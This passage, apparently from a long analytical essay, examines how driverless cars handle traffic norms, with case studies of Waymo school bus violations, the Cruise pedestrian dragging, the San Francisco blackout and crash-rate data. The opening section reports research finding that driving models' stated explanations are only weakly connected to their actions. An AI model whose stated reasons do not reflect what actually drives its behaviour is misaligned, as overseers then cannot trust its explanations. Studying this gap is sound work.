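A more direct test is to change the stated reason and see whether the car's path changes. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, recommends experiments of this kind. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran such experiments on four models, including two versions of Alpamayo, in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They kept the camera images the same and edited the model's explanation before the model produced a path. Some edits reversed the decision, replacing "stop to yield to the pedestrian" with a statement that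 the way ahead was clear. Others deleted the text, replaced it with dots, or swapped in a decision from another scene.

A model's path might shift a little after any change of wording, so Manalu and colleagues also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect. If reversing the decision moved the path by 50 centimetres and the paraphrase moved it by 30, they would attribute only 20 centimetres to the change in meaning. They then compared this remaining shift with the effect of blanking out the cameras.

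Changing the meaning had a small effect compared with blanking the cameras, across models and test sets. A second experiment erased from the images the object that the model had named as its reason, such as a stopped truck, and reran the model to see whether its explanation and path both changed. The paper concludes that the models' stated reasons are only weakly connected to what they do.

Blanking the cameras is a drastic comparison, since almost any other change would have a small effect beside it. A car should also resist some edits to its reasons. If the edited text says that the road is clear but the camera shows a pedestrian, the car should rely on the camera. But if a car disregards its stated reason whenever the images conflict with it, the car is steering by the images, and the text is a commentary that may or may not be accurate.

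Researchers could use the same tools to test for norms by changing only the double yellow line in the camera images to a broken one. If the car represents the prohibition, both its path and its explanation should then change. If only the explanation changed, something other than the line had kept the car behind the bicycle. If only the path changed, the car would be responding to the norm but giving some other reason.

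## What driverless fleets show in service

Researchers can test a driving model by changing one line in a camera image, but on public roads nobody controls the scene, and cars meet situations that no test designer imagined. American companies have to report crashes and safety defects to the government, and in some of these reports they explain what a car detected, how its software responded and what they changed afterwards.

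### Four kinds of failure

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. (The stop arm is a stop sign that folds out from the side of the bus.) A driverless car could get this wrong in four ways:

- *Fact missed*: it doesn't detect the stop arm.
- *Rule absent*: it detects the stop arm but has no rule about it.
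- *Rule misapplied*: it has the rule but lets a less important one override it.
- *Exception not seen*: it obeys the rule when it shouldn't, for example by waiting an hour behind an empty bus whose stop arm has jammed.

A missed fact is a failure of factual knowledge, while all the other failures are failures to know what one ought to do. One way to classify a real case is to ask which fix would have prevented it. Often more than one would have, so the table includes an alternative interpretation.

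| Case | Likeliest kind | Rival reading |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo cars entering closed freeway roadworks, 2026 | Fact missed | Rule absent |
| Waymo cars not stopping for flooded lanes, 2026 | Rule misapplied | Fact missed |
| Waymo cars passing school buses, autumn 2025 | Rule misapplied | Fact missed |
| A Waymo car passing a school bus in Austin, 12 January 2026 | Fact missed, by a person | Rule absent |
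| A Cruise car dragging a pedestrian, October 2023 | Fact missed | Rule absent |
| A Waymo car hitting a child in Santa Monica, January 2026 | Perhaps no failure | Rule misapplied |
| Waymo cars stuck in the San Francisco blackout, December 2025 | Exception not seen | Rule absent |

ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis after cars drive into closed highway work zones* (2026) reports at least 13 cases of cars entering closed work zones. According to the recall notice from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety, the cars might then continue at speed. Waymo planned to fix this with software that detects the zones and avoids entering them. Until the software was ready, the company restricted freeway driving, which narrowed the cars' operational design domain.

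The cars in the flood recall detected the hazard. On faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car might slow down but not stop for a lane that was "potentially" too flooded to drive through. This looks like a poor response to a known hazard, but it could also be seen as a lack of information, because a car that could measure the water's depth could determine when slowing down was enough.

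### School buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street next to a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and drove away along the other side, past the stop arm (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought there had probably been similar incidents.

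School buses in Austin, Texas, carry cameras that record drivers who pass illegally, and by late November the school district had documented 19 cases involving Waymo cars. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was still crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school, and NHTSA emailed the company to ask whether it would comply (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo declined because it believed that recent software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

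Waymo filed its explanation that December in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features that stop them from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path.

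The software wrongly put the norm against obstructing priority vehicles ahead of the norm requiring the car to stay stopped for a school bus. Waymo's fix reversed that priority, which supports calling this a misapplied rule. However, the cars had the obstruction features before August without behaving this way, and it took a bad prediction to trigger the behaviour. Since a bus that is loading children isn't trying to leave, better prediction would also have prevented many of these cases. A misapplied rule is still the stronger explanation, because some predictions will always be wrong, and a car with the right priorities would have waited anyway.

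Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November. Its recall covered 3,067 cars, and the company knew of 12 citations for the behaviour and no collisions. But the violations continued. According to Education Week (2026), Austin's count had reached 23 by 23 January, when the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't issue regulations, opened its own inquiry.

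### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

One of the later cases is unusually well documented, with a preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin stopped in the right lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The street has two lanes in each direction and a turning lane, with no barrier between them. The weather was clear and the road was dry. A Waymo car with nobody in it, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop.

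Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a remote assistance agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another driver passed the bus, going the same way as the Waymo car. The agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The driver behind followed it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and nobody was hurt.

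The car had the right rule and had already obeyed it. It went wrong after a person gave it a false answer to a factual question, so the error was one of fact, made by the person rather than the car. Investigators have not yet determined why the person made it.

But the car also had its own evidence, and its software determined how much weight to give the agent's answer. Suppose the sensor data indicated a 90% chance that the bus was loading, and that agents get this question wrong 2% of the time. The odds that the bus was loading were 9 to 1 before the answer. A "No" is 49 times as likely if the bus isn't loading, so the odds fall to 9 to 49, which still leaves a 16% chance that children are crossing. Waiting a little longer would be a trivial delay compared with that risk. On those figures, the car lacked a good rule for how low the risk must be before it passes a bus.

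When US Senator Ed Markey questioned seven operators about remote assistance, every one claimed that its system would ignore dangerous advice. Senator Markey's office (2026) says the Austin case casts doubt on this. It may be harder for a car to reject a wrong answer about facts than a dangerous instruction, because the car can detect the danger only if it has already detected the error.

In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent a month before this incident, NHTSA asked Waymo under what circumstances its cars may pass a stopped school bus and what part remote assistance plays in that decision. It also asked how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which investigators could use to calculate the rate of violations per encounter.

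In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, estimates very roughly that Waymo's cars committed these violations perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. He would also expect a system learned end to end to struggle with rare situations that have their own rules, such as a stop sign on a bus, which means something different from one on a post. He doesn't claim that this caused the Austin cases, and Waymo gives a different explanation for the autumn ones.

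On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars to determine whether the company's software fix for school bus incidents was adequate. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the agency withheld the total and that opening an inquiry is not a finding of fault. Waymo replied that it has had no school bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). That is encouraging, but a citation requires a camera or a witness, and schools were closed over the summer for part of that period.

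If most of the incidents did come after the fix, the conflict between two norms was probably not the only cause. Correcting which norm takes priority doesn't help when the car receives incorrect information that the bus has no active signals.

### The pedestrian under the Cruise car

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco until 24 October 2023, when California suspended its permits. On 2 October, a human driver in a Nissan had hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car ran her over, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the sequence from investigations that Cruise commissioned:

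1. About 8 seconds before the impact, the woman steps onto the crosswalk ahead. The Cruise car predicts that she will be clear of its lane in time, and speeds up.
2. At 4.8 seconds, the paths it predicts for her and the Nissan could collide, but the software doesn't consider that possibility.
3. At 2.9 seconds, the Nissan hits her.
4. At 0.8 seconds, she enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead. Braking now would avoid her completely, but the car doesn't send a braking command for another half a second.
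5. The car hits her at 18.6 mph. Its software classifies this as a side impact.
6. It comes to a stop 1.8 seconds after the impact. A twentieth of a second later, it starts to pull over.
7. Within 5 seconds of the impact, remote staff connect. The car is already moving.
8. At 8.8 seconds it stops for good, after software detects that a wheel is slipping.

Cruise says the car "unavoidably" struck her, which is hard to reconcile with the fourth step, though a human driver could not have reacted that fast. Cruise says the car dragged her because it classified the collision as a side impact and so pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. A map error contributed, because the car was already in the outermost lane and had no better place to pull over.

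Pulling over was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. As Koopman points out, this term implies more safety than the standard requires, which is only a stable stop. The car had already stopped before pulling over.

Whether the rule "do not move while someone may be underneath" would have been enough depends on the test for whether someone *may* be underneath. If that test relies on the car's own best estimate of what happened in the crash, the rule would not have been triggered, because the software had classified the crash as a side impact and had stopped tracking the woman as a pedestrian.

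The car didn't know what it had hit, but a broader rule would still have prevented the dragging. The car braked because it detected something in its way that it treated as a possible person. A rule such as "after hitting anything that might be a person, stay still until someone has checked" would have applied even if the car misclassified the impact. The remote staff, who saw her on the hood in the delayed video, connected little more than three seconds after the car first stopped.

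The broader rule would make cars block traffic after harmless bumps. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier blockages may have encouraged Cruise to have its cars clear the road quickly. The rule also needs exceptions, for example if the car is on fire or on a level crossing. Designers can easily write those two down, but there may be others.

(The dragging wasn't the only questionable decision. Californian law says a driver approaching someone on a crosswalk "shall reduce the speed" or take other action as necessary for that person's safety. The car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane. Koopman thinks this potentially broke the law. Cruise's engineers could answer that the prediction was correct, since she did leave the lane in time.)

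Waymo's procedure in a later crash was closer to the broader rule. On 23 January 2026, one of its cars hit a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica. According to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*, the car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote agent called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. The girl walked away with minor injuries.

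That crash also raises the problem of due care. The car was travelling at 17 mph where the limit was 25, about 40 feet outside a 15 mph school zone. It was school drop-off time, and NHTSA (2026) lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The agency is investigating whether the car used appropriate caution. If the car could brake at 7 metres per second squared, it needed about 4 metres to stop from 17 mph once braking began, and would have needed about 1.4 metres from 10 mph. The car missed no obvious fact and broke no speed limit, so whether it failed depends on how slowly it should have been going.

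### Too many questions at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco, including many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a remote agent first. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo paused its service and instructed the cars to pull over.

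If 300 cars ask a question at the same moment, 70 agents are free, and each answer takes 30 seconds, the last cars wait two and a half minutes for an answer. By then, cars behind them have reached the same junctions and may be asking too.

"Ask when unsure" is a sensible rule for a car at one broken traffic light. It needed an exception for a day when hundreds of lights were out and each question delayed the answers to the others. One could equally say that the cars lacked a rule for what to do while waiting for an answer. A test of one car at one junction would not reveal either problem, because a rule that works for one car can fail when the whole fleet follows it at once.

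In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a legal scholar, connects the second reading to the minimal risk condition. He has argued for years that the SAE standard should set a minimum for what counts as one. If a car waiting for help simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, he thinks it arguably belongs at Level 3, where a person must be ready to take over, rather than Level 4. He also observed that some of the cars were blocking each other, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order. A system that treats each car separately can't easily work out that order.

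Together, the Cruise crash and the blackout show why "stop if in doubt" is a poor default. The Cruise car should have stayed where it was, but the cars at the dark junctions should have kept moving or got out of the way.

### How much remote staff decide

A fleet's record depends on both the cars and the people who help them. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), Waymo has 70 or so agents on duty for about 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. Roughly half the agents are in the United States and half in the Philippines. Waymo reports that a message typically takes 150 milliseconds to reach an American centre and 250 to reach one abroad. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only a team in the United States that handles crashes and other incidents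 can move a stopped car.

These numbers only put an upper limit on how much judgement the agents supply. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week. If they spent every minute answering 30-second requests, they could handle 1.4 million a week, or about one for every three miles the fleet drives. The real number is surely much lower.

The kind of help the cars request also matters. A report by Senator Markey's office on remote assistance describes agents as giving approvals and clarifications in difficult or confusing situations. A clarification supplies a fact, whereas an approval is a judgement about what the car may do. The Austin question was worded as a request for a fact, but the answer worked as an approval, since the car drove on as soon as it received the answer. If many requests are like that, remote agents may be doing some of the fleet's normative reasoning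 without anyone having described it that way.

Waymo says that remote assistance has helped it expand safely. An outside audit found that the system still counts as autonomous by the industry's best practices, but that is a separate question from who supplies the judgement in hard cases.

### How often the cars crash

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The safety data published by Waymo compare their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

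| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

Over that distance, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death, and Waymo had about three. It also had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists.

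The company gets data on its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and on human drivers' crashes from police records. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Because many minor crashes are never reported to police, it raises the human injury rate to allow for an estimated 32% that go unreported, but makes no such correction for the other two rows. It also weights the human figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) applied this approach to 56.7 million miles of driving.

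The comparison leaves out freeways, where the cars had driven too little to be compared. It can't fully adjust for the time of day, and the cities it covers have little snow. The human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so beating their average is easier than matching a careful and competent driver. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone. A fleet with the American death rate for 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles, would average about three deaths over 271 million miles and have a 5% chance of none.

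IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, points the same way. It covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Researchers at the institute, rather than Waymo, went through the crash reports and judged which crashes an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

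Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate comparable crash rates for them. For now, most of the evidence that driverless cars crash less is about Waymo.

### Whether low crash rates show that reasoning is unnecessary

These figures seem to support the view that a car can behave well without explicit moral reasoning. The cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, and nobody has shown that they deliberate about right and wrong. Human drivers can deliberate, but they still drive drunk, speed and look at their phones. A car that does none of these things will avoid many crashes, even without a better understanding of how one ought to drive. The figures are therefore strong evidence that most of the safety gain on these streets doesn't depend on moral reasoning.

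Crash counts are weaker evidence about good behaviour in general, because they omit most of it. None of the 12 citations in Waymo's recall involved a collision, so they don't appear in its crash rate, and neither does the traffic that the cars held up during the blackout. Waymo's method also classifies a crash by the worst injury anyone suffers, so if the first impact had already seriously injured the woman who was dragged, the crash would have counted the same had the car stayed still.

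The absence of school bus collisions also offers limited reassurance. If one illegal pass in 1,000 injured a child, the 19 cases in Austin and the six that schools recorded in Atlanta would together have had only about a 2.5% chance of injuring anyone. A fleet could pass school buses illegally for a long time before it affected the injury statistics.

A reader who replied to Koopman's article asked whether it would be worth accepting cars that are less safe in a few rare situations if they save many lives overall. The reader added that most drivers commit ten or more violations a day. A company can usually keep the overall benefit while it fixes how its cars handle the rare situations, or keep the cars away from those situations for a few hours a day, as Austin's schools asked. If it could do neither, the trade would be hard to refuse.

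It is also uncertain whether the cars lack normative reasoning. In the recall report, Waymo wrote that a car determined it might be impeding a bus and "then reasoned that it should proceed". Waymo may have been loosely describing a few weights in a cost function. Still, the software had represented something like two duties and gave one priority over the other, which is more than following a single behavioural rule.

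The failures don't clearly favour more reasoning, though. The autumn school bus cases came from weighing one duty against another, and a rule never to pass an extended stop arm would have prevented them. A car that reasoned flawlessly might still have trusted the agent in Michigan. A simple instruction to wait would have kept the Cruise car from dragging the pedestrian. The blackout is the best case for reasoning, because a car that understood why it was asking for confirmation might have realised that waiting in a junction defeated the purpose. Even there, Waymo's fix was to give the cars information about power cuts so that they would hesitate less.
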